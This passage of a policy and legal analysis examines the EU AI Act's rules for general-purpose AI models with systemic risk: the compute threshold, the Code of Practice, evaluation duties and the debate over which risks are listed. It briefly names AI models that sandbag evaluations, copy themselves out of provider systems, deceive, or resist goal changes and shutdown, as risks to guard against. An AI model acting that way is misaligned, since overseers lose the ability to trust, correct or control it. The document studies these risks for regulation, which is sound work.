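A provider could also contest a designation based on reach alone, since Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The guidelines use the same reasoning to explain how providers can rebut the presumption. However, Article 51 refers to capabilities "or" an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission also seems to think that reach can suffice, since its guidelines say it may still designate a model after accepting a rebuttal, and its earlier FAQ said that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that lets a model use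 tools and work through a task in steps).

No designation based on reach seems to have become public by December 2026. In its guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. These factors appear in a different part of the Annex from reach.

### Why compute?

The main advantage of compute is that a provider can calculate it before training. The Commission can therefore hear about a model, and the provider can start to assess its risks, before anyone uses it. A test based on the number of users would have to wait until the biased hiring tools had customers, or rely on a sales forecast.

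Compute is also fairly hard to dispute. Chip use, running times and token counts can be checked against records, whereas a benchmark score can depend on how testers phrase the questions and how many attempts they allow. The exclusions and the 30% margin leave some room for dispute near the threshold, but the 405-billion-parameter model is far from it. The guidelines add that a single number combining model size with the amount of training data is simpler than separate thresholds for each. The high cost of training at this scale also keeps most small companies out of the regime.

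The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Recital 111 describes it as one of several relevant approximations when the Act entered into force, and says benchmarks and other indicators should supplement it.

### Where the number misleads

In 2025 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, acknowledged two problems with the threshold. He said that providers had probably trained large numbers of models with more compute than the threshold, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that less compute could also produce frontier capabilities. His statement appears in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

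The threshold is too low if many models above it are no longer among the most advanced, but too high if some models below it are among the most advanced. Raising it would release the ordinary models but leave out more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single number can correct both errors, although rebuttal and designation can correct them one model at a time. The evidence about DeepSeek rests partly on the company's own account of its training, but the Commission's acceptance of the point about its own threshold is significant.

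Distillation can transfer capability from one model to another without the compute count reflecting it. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model writes one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the smaller model, and the provider keeps this text private. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the guidelines, this compute counts toward the smaller model's total, bringing it to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model does not. Including that compute would bring the total to about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

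The parent's training compute is excluded because, if it counted, even a tiny model that learnt to imitate the 405-billion-parameter one would exceed 10^25 FLOP, however little it had learnt. But the exclusion can make a capable model look weaker than it is.

Reinforcement learning does count towards the compute total, which creates a different difficulty. A model that learns to solve mathematical problems or write software this way generates many attempts, so multiplying parameters by the size of a text collection no longer gives the right total. The provider also may not decide how much of this training to do until after the main run. And one FLOP of reinforcement learning need not add as much capability as one FLOP spent on ordinary text. If it adds more, two models with the same total can differ greatly in what they can do.

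Computation at the time of use doesn't count toward the presumption, because Recital 111 covers only what happens "prior to deployment". Suppose two companies use the same model to look for weaknesses in software. If one takes the model's first answer and the other has it try 100 approaches, test each one and keep the best, the second may find far more, although the training compute is the same. The presumption can't reflect this difference, but the Commission could respond by designating the model, since criterion (e) of Annex XIII covers autonomy and tools.

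### A biology model that cannot chat

Both routes in Article 51 apply only to general-purpose AI models, so a specialised model that isn't general-purpose cannot be classified as posing systemic risk, however dangerous it is.

The test case is ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies the known parts of a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the developer's servers, which filter requests for safety.

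Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compare these abilities with the seven steps needed for a biological attack. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, building it, turning it into a weapon and learning from tests. They say that these ratings are subjective and that nobody has confirmed them by measurement. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The size of the danger is therefore unsettled, which would be a good reason to make the provider assess it.

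Whether the Act can require this depends on what "general-purpose" means. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Recital 98 adds that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict structures and annotate functions, and other software can build on these abilities. But these tasks all belong to one field, and the Act doesn't specify whether generality within a field is enough.

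The guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. It says it favours language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Its examples of models outside the definition include those for playing chess and modelling weather or physical systems, even at 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines allow a model without language to qualify if it is unusually general, but given the examples, Qureshi and colleagues are probably right that ESM3 would struggle to qualify this way.

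They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the compute for the smallest ESM3 model and conclude that it is ten times above the 10^23 line, but that figure very likely belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. The smallest model has 1.4 billion parameters, and they report 771 billion training tokens, so the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. To reach their figure, the smallest model would have needed about 165 passes through its data, while the 98-billion-parameter version would have needed only two or three. The smallest model, which anyone can download, therefore probably fails the compute part of the test as well as the language part, and even the largest version is at about a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk.

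Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that lawmakers had models designed for biology in mind. This isn't conclusive, because large language models can also read and write biological sequences, and the wording could refer only to those. Oddly, a model designed for biology may be exempt while a chatbot that is less capable with proteins is not, even though Recital 110 names easier access to biological weapons as a systemic risk.

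### How many models, and will the line move?

There is no precise public count of models above 10^25 FLOP. The earlier FAQ referred to "a handful of companies", and the chairs of the Code's safety chapter assumed 5 to 15 providers. A provider can have several models, so the number of models may be much larger. The latest estimate is from April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, a comment for the news service MLex, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

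Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would largely settle how many of these models there are, but there is no clear public record of one. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including models above the threshold, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

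The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Act empowers it to adopt itself. Under Article 51, it "shall" do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would inform member states of its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

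Experts and governments had asked the Commission to update the training-compute threshold, but Bertuzzi found that it still had not committed to doing so by April 2026. The Digital Omnibus amended many other parts of the Act that July but left the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The threshold seems not to have changed by December.

Delay in raising the threshold burdens providers, who must notify the Commission of models that may be far from the frontier and then argue that these don't pose systemic risk. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would spare them this, but the presumption would also stop covering the 405-billion-parameter model, however many products ran on it. That would suit a regime for the most advanced models. To cover a widely used model that had fallen behind them, the Commission would have to designate it, probably mainly on the basis of its reach.

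## What must providers of these models do?

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties, on top of those for every general-purpose AI model. In the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, the provider has to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, which tries to make the model misbehave;
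- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Only the first duty is specifically about testing the model. The second is much broader, because harm from a model's use also depends on the public and on the companies that build on the model. But Article 55 doesn't specify how to assess such harm or how much risk is acceptable.

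*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the four duties into ten commitments, each with more detailed measures. Suppose the developer in the recruitment example has signed the Code and is about to train its first systemic-risk model. It notifies the Commission on 1 March, before training starts, and plans to release the model on 1 October.

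### The safety framework

Within four weeks of the notification, so by 29 March, the developer needs an approved Safety and Security Framework. This is a company document on how it will assess and reduce the systemic risks from its models. It includes:

- the points at which the developer will run quick extra tests, for instance whenever training compute has doubled;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards that will follow as the risk grows;
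- estimates of when the developer will have a model that goes beyond the highest level of risk its models have reached so far;
- who in the company is responsible for what.

The developer writes and approves its own framework. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, but the Code doesn't give the Office a veto. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows what such a document might look like, although METR cautions that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

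The framework has to be "state-of-the-art", a standard that recurs throughout the Code. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best for assessing and mitigating the risks, and the state of the art as going beyond those methods. A provider therefore can't defend a weak method by saying that its competitors use it too. But a provider seems to meet the standard if it uses the best method there is for measuring a risk, even if that method is poor.

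Commitment 8 also requires the developer to divide responsibility within the company. It could have a board committee oversee the process, make the head of research responsible for managing the risks, appoint a chief risk officer to support and monitor this work, and have internal auditors check it. The chief risk officer must not also run research or product development. If these arrangements suit the risks, the Code presumes that the developer has allocated responsibility properly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist because this part of Commitment 8 needed the most clarification.

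The developer must review the framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

### Finding the risks and testing for them

During training, the developer runs quick tests. These don't have to meet the Code's full quality rules, and the developer doesn't have to share the results yet. Before release, it must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

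The assessment always covers four specified systemic risks, including cyber offence. The developer also lists other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decides which are systemic and stem from its model. So the developer initially decides whether to consider the biased hiring tools at all.

For each risk it has identified, the developer writes scenarios for how the harm could happen. One might describe a criminal group using the model to find a flaw in hospital software. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate".

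The provider then analyses the risk using model evaluations and information from other sources. It works out how the model could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a description such as "unlikely, with high impact", so two providers may describe the same risk in ways that are hard to compare.

The rules for the evaluations themselves are stricter. Appendix 3 of the Code requires:

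- internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate for the test setting. This may require large samples and repeated runs, and keeping the test questions out of the training data;
- external validity, meaning that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test;
- reproducibility, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

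The developer must also make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do. Its testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model, and they must give the model the kind of tools it will probably have in customers' products. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

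### The external evaluators

The developer must test its model for each systemic risk and also have independent external evaluators do so. These evaluators can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions. They also need expertise in the risk and experience evaluating models.

The developer chooses the outside evaluators, though it must explain its choice to the AI Office. It can go without them if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal for risks that few outsiders know how to test.

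The AI Office held a workshop on who is qualified and independent enough to evaluate general-purpose AI models externally, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It also sought expert advice on "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models in the Commission's *Call for participants*. Its first formal information requests, in August 2026, covered external evaluation among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

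After release, the developer must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The developer sets and publishes the criteria for selecting evaluators. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Outsiders can therefore publicize problems that the developer might prefer to disclose only to the AI Office.

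### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable?

Under the Code, each provider sets its own line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, mainly by defining "systemic risk tiers" that each correspond to a level of risk. Tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, although a provider may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

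Suppose the developer bases its tiers for cyber offence on how often the model breaks into a simulated company network without human help. In this invented example, tier 1 starts at a 10% success rate and tier 2 at 50%. Under the framework, anybody may use a tier 1 model, but only vetted customers may use a tier 2 model for security work.

In testing, the model succeeds in 38% of attempts. The Code requires a safety margin because tests can miss some of a model's capabilities and safeguards can fail. The developer adds ten percentage points, for a total of 48%, so the model stays in tier 1 and everybody can use it. If the developer had used a 15-point margin or started tier 2 at 45%, the model would have been in tier 2.

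Providers must use tiers for the four specified systemic risks. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For discrimination, a provider could perhaps set a maximum gap between the scores the model gives to equally qualified men and women.

The developer may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has found both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under the Act, the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but the Code doesn't require the Office's approval for release.

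Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, criticises this dependence on providers' own criteria. She argues that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. It is hard to dispute that providers make these choices. The claim about disclosure is slightly overstated for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and keep a record of "key decisions" that it can request. But she is right that comparison is difficult, since tier 2 at one company may have little in common with tier 2 at another.

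The AI Office has started to limit providers' discretion in at least one respect. Some companies' safety policies have "marginal risk" clauses, which typically let a company relax its safeguards if competitors' models already pose a similar risk. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office held that providers may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. It took this position at a July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss the Code with the AI Office. Without some limit, each company could cite the others' models as a reason to lower its own standards.

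### Safeguards and the report to the AI Office

The developer chooses its safety mitigations, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, or opening access gradually. The mitigations have to be robust against attempts to get around them. They also have to fit the way the developer releases the model, because a filter on its servers has no effect on a copy that someone has downloaded.

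Security mitigations protect the model from theft, leaks and unauthorised access. The provider defines which attackers it wants to withstand, but they must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. They must also include insiders, among them AI models that try to copy themselves out of the provider's systems. The Code lists specific measures, such as encryption and background checks, and a provider that departs from them needs an alternative that achieves the same aim. These security rules don't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anybody can download.

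By the release on 1 October, the AI Office must have access to the developer's Model Report. This is where most of the information leaves the company. The report contains:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, how the developer ran them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
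- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from the external evaluators;
- how people are using the model or will probably use it, and the developer's plans for it over the next six months.

Only a country's national security laws can justify redactions in the report. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version with the main justification without delay. The developer keeps further technical details on file for at least ten years in case the AI Office asks for them.

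A provider has to publish only summaries of its framework and Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information.

### Once the model is on the market

The developer must keep monitoring the model after release, including in any of its own products that use it. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told the Taskforce that this can include analysing how people use the model, and that the results feed into the risk assessment.

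If a serious incident happens, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Unlawful discrimination by a recruitment tool because of the model would probably fall into the last group, but someone would have to notice the discrimination and trace it back to the model.

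The developer must update its Model Report when something seriously undermines the justification for accepting the risks. For its most capable models, it generally has to send an update at least every six months.

### How much comes from outside the model?

Testing a model can show what it is able to do, but not how many employers rely on it or what happens to the applicants. The Code asks for information from outside the model at nearly every step:

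| Step | Outside information | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the framework | Forecasts of when riskier models will arrive | Make its own estimates; it may draw on surveys and other providers' estimates |
| Identifying risks | Incidents, near misses, experience with similar models, information from the AI Office and the scientific panel | Take relevant information into account |
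| Analysing risks | Research, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels, surveys, community consultations | Gather such information, with a choice of methods |
| Designing evaluations | Expected products, tools and uses | Match the expected conditions of use |
| Deciding on acceptability | The information from the earlier steps; possibly the views of governments and other outsiders | Take the earlier information into account; disclose whether outsiders influence the decision |
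| Monitoring after release | User feedback, usage data, talks with affected people, public forums | Monitor the model and consider these methods |
| Tracking incidents | Police and media reports, social media, research, reports from users and downstream providers | Review outside sources and help others to report |
| Updating the Model Report | Incidents and changes in how people use the model or build it into products | Update the report if the old justification no longer holds |

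The regime covers more than a model's capabilities. The Code also lists the number of business users and end-users as a possible source of systemic risk. But many requirements are loose. For example, public consultation is one of eight methods a provider can choose from, and a provider might decide that a literature review and some expert interviews are appropriate.

Outside information also has a less certain effect on the final decision. If usage data showed that 5,000 employers relied on the model rather than 50, the model would stay in the same tier unless the provider had chosen to include reach or estimated harm in its tiers. The provider would have to consider the figure in its overall judgement, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

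### Models similar to an earlier one

A provider can skip part of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It makes this comparison separately for each risk.

The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model". To qualify, it must either have been through the full process, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The provider must also know the model well, as it would if it had developed the model itself, and have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

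The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- the provider foresees no materially different scenario for the risk;
- on relevant benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the old one, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- the provider knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that points to a material increase in the risk.

Suppose the developer releases a smaller, cheaper version of its model, with lower scores on every benchmark for cyber offence. The developer no longer needs external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the new version is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The Code relaxes the rules on public summaries for such models too. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain the comparison in its Model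 Report. If the old model later stops qualifying as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

This saves a lot of repetition, and it seems sensible for a risk such as help with nerve agents, where a less capable model is usually less dangerous. It is less convincing for discrimination. A cheap model may attract ten times as many employers, and its bias would then affect far more applicants even if it were no worse. The third condition could exclude such a model, but only if the provider treats wider use, which the benchmarks wouldn't show, as a reason to expect more risk.

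It is also odd that a model can serve as a reference without having been through the Code's process, just because it came out before July 2025. This exception should matter less as newer models replace the older ones.

### Who has signed?

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies that probably have no systemic-risk models, so the safety chapter may not apply to them. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave a higher number in August 2025. It is unclear why the list has shrunk, but signatories may withdraw at any time.

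xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It announced this in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025), and has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code of practice. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, dates the announcement to 18 July 2025. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

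All of these companies still have to comply with Article 55 if they place systemic-risk models on the EU market. The European Commission suggests that those that don't rely on the Code do a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with the Code's. If Meta didn't use external evaluators, for example, it could explain what it did instead and why that was adequate.

Such companies can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

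That accusation seems exaggerated, since Meta did refuse to sign the Code. But a company that refuses isn't entirely free of it, because the Commission still compares the company's measures with the Code.

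## Which risks must they assess?

Providers that sign the Code of Practice must assess four specified systemic risks, whatever the model. They must also search for others, using appendices that Samwald and colleagues wrote on the types, nature and sources of systemic risk. A provider may conclude that there are no others, but any risk it finds goes through much the same analysis as the four.

ALLAI (2025), an organisation that took part in the drafting, says providers should do this for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run.

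### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 of the Code defines them as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious people to start developing, acquiring or using such weapons, or making the possible impact significantly greater.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The causes could include deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, or the model creating or improving other AI on its own.
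- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically. Here too, making attacks significantly easier or more damaging is enough.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition stresses long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

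The drafters in effect decided that all four of these risks meet the legal definition of systemic risk. A signatory can find that one of them is low for its own model, but it can't argue that the risk isn't systemic.

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four whose definition mentions fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues note that it partly overlaps with the Digital Services Act, and describe the four as largely traditional AI safety concerns. The words "strategic" and "targeting" also suggest that a person or the model itself is aiming for an effect. When a hiring tool marks down women because of patterns in its training data, this involves no aim to change what people believe. The biased recruitment tools from earlier sections therefore fit none of the four, and a provider would have to identify that risk through its own search.

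### The search for other risks

The search starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic. The Code gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" for this list:

- major accidents, and damage to essential infrastructure or sectors of the economy;
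- harm to people's mental health across the population;
- threats to privacy and personal data, to non-discrimination, and to the freedom to express and receive information;
- harm to the environment or to the welfare of non-humans;
- threats to democratic processes or economic security, and too much power in too few hands;
- content that is illegal, false, violent, hateful or radicalising, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

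So providers have to consider discrimination, at least briefly. They then analyse each risk on their list using the characteristics in Appendix 1.2: three "essential" ones, taken from the Act's definition, and six "contributing" ones. The table gives a rough assessment of two risks against all nine.

| Characteristic | Help with a nerve agent | Biased hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Essential: specific to high-impact capabilities | Yes, if the best models help significantly more | Disputed |
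| Essential: significant impact on the Union market | Yes | Probably, because it distorts hiring |
| Essential: can spread at scale across the value chain | Yes, if products built on the model give the same help | Yes, into every tool built on the model |
| Contributing: grows with capabilities | Yes | Mixed evidence |
| Contributing: grows with reach | To some extent | Yes |
| Contributing: can happen very fast | Yes | Usually builds up over time |
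| Contributing: compounds or sets off other harms | Yes | Possibly, if one rejection makes the next more likely |
| Contributing: hard or impossible to reverse | Yes | Partly; the provider can fix the model, but not the lost years |
| Contributing: few actors or events, large impact | Yes | Arguably, since one flaw reaches hundreds of employers |

The Code doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight to give each one. Several of them describe a sudden disaster much better than a diffuse harm, meaning many small effects on many people with no single event behind them. Reach is the main exception.

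The contributing characteristics matter less than the first row, though. If a provider takes the narrow view of what is "specific" to the most advanced models, it can decide that discrimination fails an essential test, however many employers use the model. The Code offers some support for a wider view. Appendix 1.3 lists "discriminatory bias", the number of users and interactions between AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk, and a recital calls for providers to extrapolate from current adoption rates when identifying risks. But these sources are only things to consider, and a risk must still pass the specificity test.

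### How discrimination left the main list

The first two drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included large-scale discrimination in their main list of systemic risks. The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). *EU AI Act in Action*, a summary by the law firm Akin, lists that draft's six types of systemic risk, including discrimination. DLA Piper, another law firm, notes that the draft also allowed for other risks, such as those to public health.

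| Version | Risks on the main list | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; discrimination | One of six types |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; manipulation; discrimination; loss of human oversight | One of five selected risks |
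| March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; manipulation; loss of control | An example "for potential consideration" |
| July 2025 (final) | The same four | An example that providers must draw upon |

The definition in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, almost describes the recruitment case. It covered model tendencies that cause large-scale illegal discrimination. Its examples included the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and in downstream applications, which could pass discriminatory patterns on to many systems. The definition left out intentional misuse, so it was clearly aimed at accidental bias.

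The second draft of the Code would have required providers to define an unacceptable level of risk for every systemic risk they identified, so a provider would have had to decide how much discrimination was too much and explain why. The final Code doesn't require such a level for discrimination.

The second draft also had a longer list of "additional risks for consideration", which included "single points of failures" caused by reliance on a small number of models. That example disappeared in March 2025 and isn't among the examples in the final Appendix 1.1, although a provider could still consider it as a risk to critical infrastructure or economic security.

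In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and the other chairs and vice-chairs gave two reasons for the shorter list. They had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They accepted that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but found that other rules dealt with them better, naming the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They left the further risks open to avoid locking in too small a set while so much was uncertain.

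### Who objected?

Some of the Act's own negotiators were among the critics. In a letter of 25 March 2025 to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, they warned that if tests for these risks were voluntary, providers that "adopt more extreme political positions" could distort European elections (published in full in Fortune, 2025). Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fortune that the political climate might have contributed to the change.

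The negotiators' legal argument was that once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider must assess all the harms that Article 3(65) mentions, and nobody should narrow them further. This has some appeal, because it would stop a provider from testing each risk for specificity after its model has crossed the threshold. But it is hard to reconcile with the text, because Article 3(65) makes specificity part of the definition of the risk, and Article 51 deals separately with the classification of models. The negotiators' later statements about their intentions are also weaker evidence than the wording.

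The French Senate's European Affairs Committee took the same side, insisting in the Senate's *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) that assessing systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy, "is not optional". CAIDP, a policy organisation that took part in three of the working groups, also objected that the draft had made it optional to assess discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democracy.

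In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups protested that child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had moved to the optional list too. They thought the change would let model providers choose which risks to investigate, and would shift the work to the companies that build products on the models. They feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign.

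Critics also objected to the risks that stayed on the list. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, complained of too much attention to theoretical safety risks "of unclear likelihood" and too little to rights violations for which there was already evidence. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a commentary from the company that hosts open AI models, made a similar point about risk categories that lacked scientific consensus. It added that smaller developers would struggle most, because they depend on open and shared methods, which are hard to develop when experts don't agree on the problem. Models have become much more capable since 2024, so these comments are a poor guide to how likely the four risks are now, though their point about discrimination depends less on model capability.

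The final Code partly addressed the critics' objections. It dropped the heading "for potential consideration", and signatories now have to carry out the search and use the examples. It also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and Michael McNamara, another member of the European Parliament, welcomed it as a "compromise" and a "first level of protection", but worried about how it would work in practice. In a talk on *The EU Code of Practice*, Simeon Campos called the appendices' lists of capabilities, tendencies and other risk factors "pretty state-of-the-art".

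### Should fundamental rights be on the fixed list?

The Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, and the Code lists risks to them as one of its five types of risk. Yet none of the Code's four specified risks is mainly about fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes the most detailed case against this omission. It concerns the March 2025 draft, but much of its argument also applies to the final text, which kept the same four risks.

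One of CDT's better arguments is that a provider could have to report discrimination after it happens without having properly assessed the risk beforehand, because the serious incidents it must report include breaches of fundamental-rights rules.

CDT also disputes that such risks are unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cites research on prejudice against speakers of African American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. This is a useful counterexample because capability and prejudice increased together. But it covers only one form of bias, in models from 2024 or earlier, and the wider evidence on bias and model size is mixed.

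The case for the short list rests on four considerations, and they aren't equally good.

Severity is probably the best basis for choosing which risks every provider must assess. A biological attack could kill many people before anyone could respond, and nothing done later would undo it, so it makes sense to require every provider to check for this risk, even if it thinks the probability is tiny. If a provider wrongly leaves out discrimination, by contrast, courts and regulators can still act once the harm comes to light. But the Act's definition of risk also includes probability, so a list based on severity alone would miss a near-certain, moderate harm to millions of applicants.

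Proportionality is also a large part of why the code specifies only four risks. Article 56 of the Act requires the measures in a code of practice to be proportionate to the risks. Appendix 1.1 gives about a dozen examples of other risks, depending on how one groups them. If all of them became specified risks, a provider would have around 16, each with its own scenarios, evaluations, tiers and external evaluators. That would be a heavy burden, and much of the work might be superficial. This is a reason not to add a dozen risks, but restoring discrimination, one of the five risks in the second draft, would add only one.

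Measurability is a less convincing explanation for which risks are on the list. In the second draft, the drafters considered whether a risk was "assessable at the level of model providers" and whether anyone had shown that aspects of it could be assessed. A provider can test a model's hacking skills in a simulated network, but the effects of a hiring tool depend on the employer, the instructions and the applicants. Discrimination still met these criteria in December 2024, and it is fairly easy to give a model identical CVs with different names and compare the scores. It seems harder to measure whether a model could shift the beliefs of a large population without people noticing, yet harmful manipulation is on the list.

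The drafters removed these practical considerations in March 2025, explaining that they could change and might depend on each signatory's situation. They don't appear in the final Appendix 1.2, so a provider can't leave a risk out of its search just because it is hard to measure.

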